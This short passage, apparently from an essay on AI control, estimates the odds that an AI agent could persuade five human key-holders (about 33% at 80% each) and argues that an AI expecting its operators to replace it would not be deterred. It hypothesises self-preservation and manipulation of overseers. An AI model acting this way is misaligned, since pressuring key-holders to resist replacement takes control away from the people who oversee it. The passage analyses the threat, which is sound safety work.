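An agent could still try to persuade the people who hold the keys. If it needed five of them and had an independent 80% chance of persuading each, it would persuade all five only 33% of the time, and any one of them might report it. Those odds would deter the AI with a position worth 900, but not one that expected its operators to replace it next month.
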